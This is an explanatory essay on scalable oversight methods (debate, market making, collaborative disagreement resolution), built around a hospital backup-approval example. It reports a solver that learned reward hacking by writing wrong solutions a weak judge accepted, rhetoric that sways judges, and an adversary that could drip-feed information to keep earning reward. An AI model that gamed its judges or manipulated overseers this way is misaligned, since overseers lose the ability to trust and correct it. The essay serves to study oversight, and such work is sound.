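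In early experiments, debate worked best as a way of getting hidden facts to the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When other researchers removed the hidden passage later that year, judges who watched a debate no longer consistently did better than judges who answered the question on their own. The hospital is closer to the first case, since the AI has read the logs and the overseer hasn't.

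Carro and colleagues tested debate without withholding a passage from participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, one defending the true statement and the other the false one. Each participant read one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single AI had not improved it. The gain is encouraging, but random guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%, so some people may have dropped a false belief without finding a good reason for the true one. When groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

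AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. Without any prompting about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A hospital that replaced its overseer with a cheap AI judge might therefore get worse decisions from debates that would have helped a person.

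Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates in which one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Their explanation is that the critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only five pairings.

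An overseer can check a critique more easily when the critic points to something specific, such as an unreadable file that the overseer can try to open. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable to the first critique, so the hospital may need only one page from a second AI assigned to look for reasons to halt.

The way each side presents its case still affects the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report a study with 369 people in which rhetorical techniques such as jargon and fallacious reasoning moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although the underlying evidence was the same.

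Training can strengthen such techniques, because AIs learn whatever earns reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

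This worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself. So even in a debate, somebody outside it has to decide how much each side may say, because the decisive fact may be left out if the limit is too tight or hidden among other material if it is too loose.

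### Adding facts until the verdict stops moving

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes adding facts until an AI's forecast of a human's opinion stops changing. This AI, the predictor, forecasts what the human will think about a question at the end of the process. A second AI, the adversary, then shows the human whatever will move their opinion furthest from that forecast. The predictor revises its forecast, and the adversary tries again. The name comes from an analogy with a financial market, in which the predictor sets a price and the adversary profits by moving it.

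In the hospital, the predictor might start with a 90% chance that the overseer will approve. The adversary presents errors from a log, and the forecast drops to 30%. The adversary then presents the fault in the logging tool that explains the errors, and the forecast rises to 85%, where it stays if no further message would change it. After training on many questions, developers would discard the adversary and use the predictor alone. Without anyone having to list the facts, the predictor should then forecast what the human would think "after seeing all relevant information", which is almost exactly V(relevant facts).

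But the procedure treats a fact as relevant only if it changes the human's opinion. This is the causal criterion again, with an adversary searching for the facts, so the photographs of the injured patient would count if they upset the overseer enough to change their opinion. Hubinger hopes that the adversary would expose its own earlier lies, since revealing one also changes the human's opinion, and he would let it question earlier versions of itself to find them. He accepts that people may still settle on a false answer if they find the false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

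The adversary must also care only about its next move. If it plans ahead, it can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces that each move the forecast a little.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with AI models only. The same model played both parts and answered questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The process stopped after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. Compared with the models' first answers, average accuracy changed by between −1 and +10 percentage points, depending on the model family and the type of question. Most of the averages improved, but some individual models did worse.

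A tolerance of 0.2 would be far too loose for the records example. Suppose the last three estimates of the chance of corruption are 0.08, 0.17 and 0.26. The process stops because they lie within 0.18 of each other, even though the estimates are still rising and the better choice changes from finishing to halting after the first one.

A tighter tolerance doesn't solve the problem if the evidence comes in small pieces. Suppose the chance of corruption starts at 0.1 and each of 1,000 log lines multiplies the odds by 1.001. After three lines the chance is 0.1003, which looks stable. After all 1,000 it is about 0.23, and the overseer should halt. It takes 589 lines to reverse the verdict, and a process that stops when the chance seems stable would stop before then. A good adversary would avoid this by summarising all the lines in one message, provided the overseer could check the summary.

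A commenter on Hubinger's post makes a related objection with coins. A human wants to know how many of a large number of flips came up heads but can look at only one flip at a time. They count the heads they have seen and assume that half of the remaining flips are heads, so each new flip moves their answer by half a head. If there are 1,000 flips and room for 20 messages, their answer must end between 490 and 510, even if the true number is 560. The commenter concludes that the adversary can keep earning rewards by revealing random flips, so the predictor need not settle on the truth. Hubinger replies that an adversary truly optimizing only for its next move wouldn't adopt this strategy, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such short-sightedness.

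Some facts, like the two checksums, change the verdict only when the overseer has both, so a process that adds one fact at a time and stops when the verdict doesn't change will stop after the first. It will also stop early for an overseer who approves everything, because their verdict is stable from the first message.

### Agreement that settles on the wrong answer

Experiments confirm that opponents can reach agreement without finding the truth. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong AI models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The models looked for the source of their disagreement and were free to change their minds. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, usually within a few turns, and one of the weaker models acting as judge accepted the agreed answer 605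 times out of 607.

The judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The weakest judges improved the most. Both experts supported nearly all of the final answers, but more than a third were still wrong. An overseer who followed the better of the two models in each pairing would have been right 64.6% of the time without any discussion.

Carro and colleagues saw panels of AI judges reach agreement for poor reasons when they discussed a debate. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, where they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies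 of one AI are therefore a poor substitute for the body of professional opinion that *McCulloch* requires.

How much a settled verdict tells the overseer depends on how good the critic is at finding contrary facts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some fact in the logs would reverse the approval, and the critic finds such a fact, if it exists, with probability d. If the critic finds nothing, the remaining chance that there is one is

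0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8).

With d = 0.9 this is about 0.02, so the overseer can be fairly confident that the facts suffice. With d = 0.3 it is about 0.15, and the critic's failure to object shows little more than that it has run out of arguments. The verdict looks equally stable in both cases, so the overseer can't tell them apart by watching the debate. Extra rounds between the same two parties may not help, because they will probably miss the same facts again.

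The hospital can estimate d by planting known faults in practice backups and counting how many the critic reports. It should include faults that only show up in combination, as with the checksums, and harmless anomalies that shouldn't stop a job. The estimate will still be too high for faults nobody at the hospital has thought of, since the hospital can't plant those.
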